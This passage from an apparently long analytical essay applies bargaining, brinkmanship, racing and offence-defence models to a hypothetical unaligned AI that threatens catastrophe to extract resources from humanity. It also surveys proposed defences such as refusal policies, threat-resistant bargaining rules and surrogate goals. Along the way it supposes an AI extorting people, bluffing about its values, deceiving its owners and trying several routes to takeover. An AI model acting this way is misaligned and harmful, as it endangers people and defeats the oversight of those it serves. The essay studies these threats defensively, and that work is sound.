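With p at 5%, b at 49 and k at 1, the left side is about 47 and the right side is 0.05. A 5% risk leaves the minority a 95% chance of being able to benefit from its reputation, which certain destruction would rule out.

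Schwarz and Sonin give the example of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries, so the king at first ignored his demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, and the king gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

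The result holds only if the victim sees every dangerous act and the blackmailer can repeat such acts without limit. If the blackmailer can do harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing. An unaligned AI would therefore have to show that it was endangering the world, and survive to do it again, while humans were trying to shut it down.

The model also has many equilibria. In some, the victim pays and nothing dangerous ever happens, but in others the blackmailer runs the risk regularly, for instance every five years. If each episode carried a 5% risk of war, war would be more likely than not within 70 years.

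Risks that look tolerable one at a time add up. Ten crises, each with a 5% chance of disaster, give about a 40% chance of at least one disaster, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. A majority that refused to concede in all ten would expect to keep 60% of its 99 points, or about 59.

Giving in would not leave the majority much better off. To avoid a 5% risk, it should be willing to hand over up to 5% of what it has. If it hands over 5% ten times, it also ends up with about 59 points, and the minority would then have 41 without ever having created a risk above 5%.

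The process eventually stops because each concession gives the minority more to lose. After 13 concessions the split is about 51 to 49, and the minority would no longer accept a 5% chance of losing everything to gain another two or three points. Small threats therefore lead to roughly the even split that Nash's rule gives for one large threat, at least if both sides value each point equally.

The payments might also make the AI stronger, especially if they consisted of computers or factories. Schwarz and Sonin study this for an aggressor that expects to profit from war. If payments shift the balance of power and both sides are risk-averse, there may be no stable agreement, and the victim may prefer to fight early, while its chances are better.

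### Could an aligned AI copy the posture?

Humans would be harder to extort if their own AI were as willing to risk disaster as the unaligned AI. Their AI would need to actually be indifferent to disaster, bind itself to taking the risk, or bluff convincingly.

Real indifference between disaster and conceding means giving the negotiation to an AI whose values differ from those of the people it represents, so it would be somewhat unaligned itself. If the AI rated both outcomes at 50, it would hold out at any risk of disaster below 100%. But at a 90% risk, the majority would expect only about 10 points from holding out, compared with 50 from conceding. Humans would also need to make sure that the AI's indifference did not affect its other decisions.

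The majority can make a binding commitment to refuse without anyone wanting disaster, but it must do so first, and the minority must see it. The majority already holds 99, so the commitment helps it only if it stops the minority from making a commitment of its own. The minority can expect to gain by pressing its demand unless it is more than 98% sure that the majority has committed itself. A less credible commitment would therefore be worse than none, because the minority would go ahead and the majority could no longer give in.

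If both sides bind themselves not to back down, disaster follows, even though each would rather accept the other's terms. If each side has a 50% chance of having bound itself before they meet, and neither knows whether the other has, the chance of disaster is 25%.

Staking a forfeit is less drastic. If the majority arranged to lose another 30 points whenever it conceded to a threat, conceding would leave it with 20 points instead of 50, and its critical risk would rise from 49% to 80%. It could still give in if the danger became extreme, but it would then be much worse off than if it had staked nothing.

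Bluffing requires the least sacrifice if it works. McManus cites a model by Acharya and Grillo in which a rational leader can sometimes get a better bargain by pretending to be crazy. But everyone knows that most people want to live, so a claim that humanity does not care about extinction would be hard to believe. An unaligned AI can bluff more easily because humans may not be able to check what it wants. If an opponent tested the human side's bluff, the human side would have to back down or take the risk it had only pretended to accept. An AI able to deceive a capable opponent about its values could probably deceive its owners too.

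### Fast but dangerous development

A reckless agent can also gain an advantage without threatening anyone, by developing powerful technology faster than is safe. The whole world shares the risk, but the agent that wins gets most of the benefit.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each developer has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the developer down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is the loser's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

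Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. The laggard would then get about s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. Overtaking is better for the laggard if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

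If the rival thinks losing is as bad as disaster, e is 1, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. The chance of disaster is then at least 70%. With the same lead, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 if e is 0.5, and can be fully safe if e is 0.3 or less. An unaligned AI that expects nothing from a human victory has an e of 1. A believable promise to leave it some share of the future would reduce e, which would let the human side be more careful.

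These results hold only if the danger is shared. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the setback from unsafe development falls only on the developer that ignored the precautions, which gives developers some reason to take them. A factory fire fits this model, but an engineered pathogen that escaped would also endanger everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their behaviour. The experiment involved people in an artificial race, so it supports the point about incentives more than any prediction about AI.

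Greater danger can discourage racing if both competitors care about it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. A competitor indifferent to disaster would not slow down as the risk rose, so only its rival would hold back.

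Whether the cautious side should take the same risks as its opponent depends on how much it would lose by not doing so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

That objection is weaker against an AI that would go ahead anyway. Suppose such an AI adopts a technology with a 2% risk of destroying everything. If the majority also adopts it, the majority adds another 2% risk but keeps its 99 points if the world survives. On average, adopting is worthwhile for the majority only if it would lose more than about two points by abstaining.

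That calculation assumes the majority develops the technology once and shares the results. If 99 human groups each took the risk separately, the combined danger would outweigh any plausible loss of market share.

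## Theories of refusing threats

Bargaining theory and brinkmanship theory both assume that the majority will concede if the threat is bad enough. The main reply is that the majority could refuse every threat and make sure everyone knows it. An extortionist that expects a refusal has nothing to gain from a threat and would be worse off after carrying it out, so it should leave the majority alone.

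Tobias Baumann, who writes about how conflicts between future agents could cause suffering, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000.

Suppose Bob never pays under any circumstances. Whether this protects him depends on Alice.

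| Alice's situation | If she leaves Bob alone | If she threatens and Bob refuses | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows Bob's policy before she decides | $10,000 | $9,500 | She leaves him alone and he keeps $10,000 |
| She has already bound herself to press unless he pays | No longer possible | $9,500 | He loses everything |
| She can't read his policy and thinks he is as likely to pay as not | $10,000 | $9,500, though she expected $10,250 on average | He loses everything |
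| She would pay $600 to see him ruined | $10,000 | Worth $10,100 to her | He loses everything |

In the third row, the threat is worth making if Alice thinks the chance that Bob will pay is more than one in three. In the last row, she would press the button even with no hope of payment, so Bob's reputation for refusing makes no difference. This isn't really extortion, because she has her own reason to do the harm. Bob could pay her $200 to leave him alone, and both would be better off. But if he makes an exception and pays people who enjoy his ruin, ordinary extortionists have a reason to pretend that they enjoy it too.

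Whether Bob should refuse therefore depends on how many threats refusing prevents. If he always paid, anyone with such a button would threaten him, and each threat would cost him $1,000. If he never paid, only people who weren't deterred by his refusal would attack, but each attack would cost him $10,000. Refusing is better if fewer than one in ten potential extortionists would attack anyway.

In Christiano's example, the majority should refuse to hand over half if the chance that the AI attacks a known refuser is below 49%, a threshold called the majority's critical risk. For a demand of one point, the threshold is only about 1%, so a policy of never conceding anything is harder to justify the smaller the demand.

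### When extortion pays

Baumann argues that extortion works well only if three conditions hold strongly enough. The extortionist must have much more to gain than to lose. The victim must have much less to gain than to lose by refusing. The threat must hurt the victim much more than it hurts the extortionist.

Alice meets all three. She could gain $1,000 or lose $500. If Bob refuses, he could save $1,000 or lose $9,000 more than if he had paid. The button would cost him 20 times as much as it would cost her.

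The minority in Christiano's example easily meets the first and last conditions. The condition on the victim barely holds, because the majority could save almost as much by refusing successfully as it would lose if the refusal failed. If the minority demanded only 10 points, the majority could save 10 by refusing successfully but lose 89 if the refusal failed, so a smaller demand may be harder to resist.

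Retaliation makes extortion less attractive. Baumann supposes that Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in response, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. The threat is then worthwhile to her only if she thinks he is at least 71% likely to pay, up from 33%. Retaliation is no use after a doomsday attack has succeeded, but it could deter smaller attacks and attempts that might fail.

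Refusing also protects a victim's reputation. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models a negotiation in which one side makes an offer in every period and the other can veto it, in which case neither gets anything for that period. Accepting a bad offer reveals weakness, and worse offers follow. The side with the veto is therefore reluctant to accept even an offer that is better than nothing, so brinkmanship usually fails in the model. The side with the veto can also do better by setting a precondition and refusing to look at any offer that falls short of it, as long as the other side is likely to meet the precondition.

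A disaster in Hwang's model lasts only one period, so the victim survives to benefit from its reputation. The argument therefore supports refusing limited threats much more strongly than refusing a threat to destroy everything.

Baumann also considers whether a victim could protect itself by splitting into many agents. If they coordinated perfectly, anyone who threatened one of them could gain only that agent's resources but would face retaliation from all. If an extortionist threatened them all at once, each would have a reason to leave it to the others to give in, and giving in would be pointless if too few did. Both effects make extortion harder. Without coordination, however, an extortionist could threaten the agents one at a time, and Baumann is not confident that splitting would help.

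### Who commits first

People who expect capable agents to refuse extortion often appeal to updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, even if a different action now looks better. It might ignore evidence that a threat is credible, because an agent that responds to such evidence gives others a reason to produce it. Refusal deters extortion only if the extortionist learns of the policy before committing to the threat.

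However, an extortionist can reason in the same way. It can adopt a policy of carrying out its threats whenever a victim refuses, because it gains from anyone who gives in to that policy. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. In his view, the victim might refuse and so never receive a threat, but it is just as plausible that the extortionist would commit itself and the victim, seeing this, would give in. Greater intelligence on both sides does not settle which of these happens.

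Being the worse predictor can be an advantage. If an AI can predict humans perfectly but humans can't predict the AI, humans can bind themselves to refuse its threats and the AI will know that they mean it. The AI has no equally convincing way to show its own commitment. It could avoid this disadvantage by committing itself before it examines what the humans have done.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents may want to commit themselves as early as possible, and that commitments made too early can end in disaster. The problem affects what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone created their present options maliciously. Such an agent gives in to an opponent that has already committed itself, so both sides have a reason to commit early. The agent may then bind itself to a demand before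 it has thought about what the other side will accept.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally took the optimistic side (ASI means artificial superintelligence). It argued, in part, that an agent can easily avoid being influenced by another's commitments by making its own before simulating the other. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw and now makes a narrower claim. If both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution could stop the overlap from leading to disaster, for example if humans insisted on 99% and the AI on 2%. It would help much less if the AI insisted on half.

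Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a softer policy than outright refusal for disputes over what is fair. Suppose Bob thinks an even split of $100 is fair and Alice demands $60 of it. Bob accepts with a probability just under five in six, so Alice expects slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by asking for more than half. Bob still expects about $33, while he would get nothing by refusing.

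The same policy is far more dangerous against a doomsday threat. If humans think 1% is the AI's fair share and it demands half, they must concede less than 2% of the time to avoid rewarding the demand. If the AI had already bound itself to carry out the threat, the chance that the world is destroyed would be more than 98%.

### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

Another approach is to change the rule by which agents divide things, so that inventing a threat brings no reward. The coco value, by contrast, gives the minority half the world for having a weapon that it never uses. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, traces this to the assumption that gaining options should never leave a player worse off, which Diffractor rejects. We might make concessions to someone whom bad luck has left with no choice but to harm us, but that is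 no reason to make them to someone who could stop.

Diffractor would take a fallback seriously only if the other side would want to use it when talks fail, which rules out a fallback chosen because the victim hates it. One commenter objects that agents are free to choose their policies, so an agent could choose to do harm if bargaining broke down. The coco value would then describe a real possibility.

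Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. Its main requirement is that adding destruction buttons to any game must not change the solution, however powerful the buttons are. Every player has these buttons and can press them alongside any other move, destroying up to some fixed amount of another player's payoff at no loss to themselves.

The two-player version assumes that the players can pay each other and are equally likely to move first. The first mover expects the other player to choose the reply that is best for itself, and pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total payoff. The first mover can therefore get that total minus what the other player could get from its own best reply. The other player then offers to move to the best outcome overall and keeps the rest. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

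In the 99-to-1 case, suppose the minority moves first. If it does nothing harmful, the total is 1 and the majority could get 0.99 by itself, so the minority can extract 0.01. If it burns 0.3 of the majority's wealth, the total falls to 0.7 and the majority's best payoff falls to 0.69, so the minority can still extract only 0.01. If it destroys everything, it can extract nothing. When the majority moves first, it only has to leave the minority the 0.01 that the minority could get by itself. The ROSE value is therefore 99 to 1.

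If the minority values the ruins at 0.4, its ROSE value is 0.4. The majority gives the minority exactly enough to make it give up something it really wants. Nash's rule would give the minority 0.7.

Diffractor admits that the method does not stop conditional threats, which are threats to do damage only if the victim refuses a demand. A destruction button, by contrast, does the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose the minority can set a device that destroys everything unless the majority hands over the whole world. The majority gets nothing either way, but conceding keeps the total at 1, so a minority that moves first can extract all of it. The minority's ROSE value is the average of this 1 and the 0.01 it gets when it moves second, which is 0.505.

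The ROSE value thus returns to roughly an even split for the kind of threat Christiano described. It does better in smaller disputes because it limits the extortionist's reward to what it could gain from its demand. If a threat would cost the victim $100 but could win the extortionist only $10, it is worth about $10 at most, even if the extortionist threatens greater harm. A later comment on the proposal reports a different rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, though much of it still needs checking.

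Diffractor also has no argument that such rules follow from more basic facts about how agents behave. The ROSE value is a norm that agents could agree to use. An extortionist that does better under another rule would have to be persuaded or forced to accept the ROSE value.

### Redirecting a threat

Refusal and threat-resistant rules are meant to deprive the extortionist of its reward. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2018) proposes a way to make carried-out threats harmless without removing that reward. An agent would adopt an extra, otherwise meaningless goal, in the hope that extortionists will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about.

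*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless Bob's AI agent leaves a market. Bob instructs the agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

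This is a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the term as a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The change is safe because nobody has to predict how the conflict would have gone. The paper constructs such changes through renegotiation. Each side acts through a computer program, and if the programs are about to produce a wasteful outcome, they switch to one that is better for at least one side and no worse for the others.

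In Christiano's example, humans could give their AI the surrogate goal of preventing the unaligned AI from destroying its own 1% of the world. The unaligned AI would lose exactly as much by carrying out that threat as by destroying the world, but humans would keep their 99%. For this to work, the humans' AI would have to be as willing to give up half the world to prevent this destruction as to prevent extinction, so the unaligned AI could still get half. A policy of refusing threats would protect the humans' share, but at some risk to the world.

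The unaligned AI would also have to believe that the goal was real. Humans would be strongly tempted to cheat, because once the AI had switched to the harmless threat, humans could refuse its demands and lose nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues studied a similar problem in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether models reacted to both in the same way. Simply instructing the models to do so worked much less well than either further training or a three-step method.

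In the three-step method, a model first checks whether a scenario contains a threat to the surrogate goal. If it does, the model is given a separate prompt to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, then a third prompt to respond to the rewritten version. The third prompt omits the fact that the original threat was harmless, so that fact can't make the model less likely to give in. The method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. These tests examine whether a developer can build such an agent, not whether an extortionist would trust it.

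Choosing the surrogate is also difficult. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. If the harmless threat takes more resources to carry out than the real one, the extortionist has no reason to switch. Even if both take the same resources, the extortionist has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the target is slightly less willing to give in to the real one. An AI that values the result of the destruction would also refuse to switch, because burning its own resources would give it nothing it wants.

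### What executed threats could cost

Refusal looks different if the threat is to create something worse than extinction. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider such threats in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could share a very good future. They think trade could help a great deal, since groups that want different things can often each get most of what they want, but threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

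Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that executed threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. This holds on moral views that give bad things more weight than good ones, or if extreme harms take far fewer resources to produce than equally large benefits. For example, if one unit of resources spent on harm cancelled the good done by 49 units, spending 2% of all resources on executed threats would cancel all the good done by the other 98%. If threats used a large fraction of resources, most of the value could be lost even on views that weigh good and bad equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the worst cases could be worse than extinction.

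This makes a policy of universal refusal harder to defend. Such a policy might prevent nearly all threats and still do more harm than good if extortionists carried out the few that remained. But giving in also has a drawback. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

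Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been published about them, partly because spreading such research could make threats more likely. They conclude that preventing threats is worth considerable effort, even if it requires sacrifices. One remedy they consider is a legal system that reliably stops threats, but they doubt that all parties would agree to it or that it would last.

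Baumann's analysis suggests why agreement on rules against extortion might be difficult. Extortion destroys value overall, so agents that don't know whether they will be extortionists or victims should want such rules. An updateless agent might even refuse to extort anyone, reasoning that it could as easily have been the victim. But an agent that is confident it will only make threats would lose from the rules. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world and little that others could threaten would be in that position, so humans would probably have to impose the rules on it.

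## Models of attack and defence as both sides spend more

How much a destructive threat can extract depends heavily on how likely the attack is to succeed. Bargaining theory takes that likelihood as given, while research on the offense-defense balance studies what determines it and how it changes as both sides spend more.

### Measuring the balance

The usual definition of the offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and favours the defender. The same ratio works for other attacks, such as stealing data, once we decide what counts as success.

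Critics had objected that nobody can measure such a ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerated the difficulty, but expected their own approach to attract new criticism.

A single ratio can hide the effect of scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that some definitions imply that if $3 million defeats $1 million, $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million. This can be wrong. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a defender who pays twice as much to finish it gets far more than twice the protection. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this mistake because it refers to what the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change as the defender spends more.

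A more basic objection is that there is no single balance to measure, because the balance depends on what the attacker wants. In a 2026 essay, The Course Correct criticises the idea that we can make the world safe mainly by speeding up defensive technology. The essay gives the example of a country that would have to outspend its mountainous neighbour three to one to take half the neighbour's land. Taking all of it might require only equal spending, if the neighbour had too few people to defend the whole country.

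The balance of attack and defence also depends on who attacks. Suppose the mountainous country could take half of the other's land by spending only a sixth of what the other spends on defence. Multiplying the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, gives 1/2. Because the product is below one, each country needs less money to overcome a given amount of spending on defence than to withstand the same amount of spending on attack. Both then have a reason to strike first, even though one of them is hard to invade. Humans and an unaligned AI would be in the same position if humans could easily destroy its data centres but could not protect themselves from its pathogens.

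Defences against one enemy can even help another. In the essay's example, a country builds walls to keep out a neighbour's army. A different neighbour has never used its biological weapons, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, but the walls remove that fear.

These examples are a good reason to distrust general claims that AI "favours defence". But we can still try to measure what it would cost to disable a particular system, and what it would cost to prevent that.

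### Why attack can gain first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software to study how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides increase their spending together. In both kinds of model, extra spending helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at several points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender's best plan is to spread its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. Only a limited number of troops can fight effectively at one point, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through. The table applies the model's formula to a front with ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, where the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at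 a point to break through.

| Units on each side | Defending units at each point | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two units, for example, the attacker fills two points and loses 0.4 of a unit at each, so 1.2 units get through. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough troops at any of them to break through.

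Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops along the coast. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could more comfortably have defended every plausible beach, and if both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Each side searches for flaws, and the defender fixes those it finds. If a program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, an attacker with effort A facing a defender with effort D can expect to hold

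A × (N − D) / N

unpatched flaws, as long as neither effort exceeds N. With 100 flaws, the attacker expects to hold 9 if both sides make 10 units of effort, 25 if both make 50, and 9 again if both make 90. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker alone.

The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort also changes as the defender does more. Suppose the attacker wants to hold one unpatched flaw on average. If the defender puts in 50 units of effort, the attacker needs only 2, a ratio of 1 to 25. If the defender puts in 99 units, the attacker needs 100. The balance for one program can therefore move from strongly favouring attack to roughly even while the technology stays the same.

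Both models assume that a defender can make any single point safe and can cover every point if it spends enough. The second assumption probably fails for missile defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of working, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. On average, an attack with 10 missiles lands one hit and an attack with 1,000 lands 100. The ship would be safe if it could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that drones that can hover and coordinate could form such a wall.

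A shift towards attack can sometimes leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any wars are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. Humans would not benefit from a shorter war against unaligned AI if losing it meant extinction.

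### The chance of at least one unpatched flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe count how many flaws the attacker can expect to hold. But if one flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance that the attacker holds at least one matters more. The following example and its numbers are made up.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one unpatched flaw is then

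1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker expects to hold | Chance that it holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

If both sides' tools improve from finding 1% of flaws to finding 99%, the program ends up no safer than it started and is much less safe in between. The defender benefits only from the last small improvements. In a program with 10,000 flaws, even if both sides find 99.9% of them, the attacker is almost certain to find one that the defender missed. Both would have to find about 99.999% to bring that chance down to 10%.

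The defender must also fix the flaws it finds. If it has a 99.9% chance of finding each of the 100 flaws but fixes only 99% of those in time, the attacker's chance rises from 10% to about 67%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when the two sides tend to discover the same flaws, which might happen if both use similar automated tools. Suppose each side finds half of the 100 flaws, but the defender finds 99% of those that the attacker finds. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed then falls from nearly 100% to 39%.

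The defender also does much better with more resources. In Christiano's example, humans have 99 times the resources of the unaligned AI. If they are also 99 times as likely to find each flaw, the risk is greatest when humans find half the flaws, and even then the AI has only a 22% chance of holding one that they missed. If humans find 99% of the flaws and the AI finds 1%, that chance falls to about 1%. A large majority of resources provides a lot of protection, though a 22% risk would still be intolerable if one flaw could end the world.

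Such models can show whether extra effort raises or lowers the risk only if we know roughly what proportion of the flaws each side has already found. We don't, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study, the most sophisticated they knew of, which supports the view that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders. If so, more effort on both sides would have helped attackers at that time, but Garfinkel and Dafoe did not think the study settled the matter. AI tools that increase both sides' efforts could have taken us past the point of greatest risk or only closer to it.

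We can't tell where we stand from history either. Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) examines the question over a long period, partly through a graph of war deaths per person. One commenter replied that the graph has a logarithmic scale, so its bumps represent changes of several orders of magnitude. The commenter also guessed that wars tend to end because people give up once a certain proportion have died, but an AI that wanted everyone dead would have no reason to stop at that point.

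### When one breach is enough

Suppose a defender has 1,000 sites and an attack on each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63%. If each success ruins only its own site, the defender expects to lose one site, a negligible loss for a majority with 99% of the world's resources. But if a single success is enough to ruin everything, the defender has about a 63% chance of losing everything with the same defences.

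This weakest-link problem explains why attackers often seem to have an advantage. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than building a complete defence. They also note that the same AI system may favour attack in one field and defence in another, so the damage one breach can do has to be considered case by case.

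A contagious pathogen is closest to the extreme where one breach is enough, because it spreads by itself after a single release. Defenders can slow its spread with vaccines or cleaner indoor air, so they don't have to guard every place where someone might release it. But a vaccine usually protects against only one pathogen or a group of related ones, and an attacker can choose a different one. Developing a vaccine for every possible pathogen would be hopeless, so a defence against all of them would have to rely on measures that work against many at once, such as air filtration. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work.

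A flaw in one company's website may harm only that company, while a flaw in a widely used operating system could expose millions of computers. The shared system also helps the defender, because one patch can fix the flaw on all of them if their owners install it before the attack.

Damage to a power grid often affects only the area around it. But when a substation is lost, the remaining lines have to carry more power, and if they overload, the failure can spread across a region. Operators can limit the spread by disconnecting the damaged part. The more independently a grid's sections can run, the more it resembles the 1,000 separate sites rather than a single target.

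Several imperfect defences can protect a single target well if an attack has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis that the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2025, recommends this kind of layered defence. But layers help only against the kinds of attack they cover. Even excellent cyber security, for example, does not stop a plague. An AI that can try three independent routes to takeover, each with a 10% chance of working, has about a 27% chance of succeeding by at least one.

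### Do attackers and defenders need the same skills?

If defenders have to find the same weaknesses as attackers, humans may need an AI that could itself cause a catastrophe. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* similarly argues that, to protect humanity indefinitely without limiting its potential, an aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it defends against. The aligned AI may need these capabilities at a higher or lower level, and may also need others, such as the ability to track suspects.

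One reason is that both sides have to understand the same things. A person who breaks into computers and a person who secures them both need to know how operating systems work and how they tend to fail. Defenders also have to look for weaknesses before an attack if the attack would do too much damage for them to learn from it. Even a very unequal conflict can contain equal fights. For example, an army and a guerrilla force use different strategies, but when their soldiers meet, both need to shoot well. If the thesis is right, humans can't rely on a weak AI to protect them from a strong one.

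The author thinks the thesis may be too strong. Releasing a plague and preventing one are different tasks, so the claim that prevention requires the same skills as release needs an argument, and in many cases it may be false. The attacker has to find one weakness, while the defender has to make sure that none exists, which it can sometimes do without finding weaknesses one by one. Programmers can use mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws, as the developers of the seL4 microkernel did for the core of an operating system. That takes different skills from breaking into one. Similarly, an engineer can design an air filter without knowing how to make the virus it will catch.

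In the discussion of *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, the author also distinguishes the thesis from Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The symmetry thesis implies that the defending AI must be at least as capable as the attacking one, while strategy-stealing implies that it need not be more capable. If both were true, having an AI about as capable as any hostile one would be both necessary and sufficient for humans to defend themselves. The author suspects that neither is entirely right.

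Even if both sides needed the same skills, their costs could be very different. An aligned AI might understand a pathogen as well as the unaligned AI that designed it and still need to get a vaccine to eight billion people. The unaligned AI would need only enough of the pathogen to start an outbreak.

### What an aligned AI is allowed to do

An aligned AI with enough skill and money might still fail to act in time. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a world in which careful developers have an aligned AI and someone less careful releases a dangerous one. He argues that the careful developers might fail to protect the world, partly because destruction is often easier than defence. They would also restrict their own AI because they would want to supervise it, obey the law and avoid harming bystanders,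 while the dangerous AI would operate without these limits. An adequate defence might therefore require drastic measures that careful people would be unwilling to take.

According to the Observatory's analysis, a private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but might have few legal options elsewhere. An AI police force could act more widely, but only within its own country and only after a crime. If an unaligned AI could take over without breaking any law, for instance by persuading people to give it power, the police would never have grounds to stop it. An AI army could act abroad, but other countries might treat this as an act of war.

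An aligned AI also benefits from obeying the law, because it may have legal access to money, staff and official cooperation that a hostile AI would have to steal or obtain by deception. The analysis nevertheless rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present and cyber security as moderately favouring it, though it calls these ratings speculative.

Governments could pass laws giving defensive AI wider powers, but according to the analysis, they could themselves be dangerous and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the threat. If an attack might take only days, governments would have to decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and whether the order applies to computers in another country.

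## Cost records from war: missiles, drones and mines

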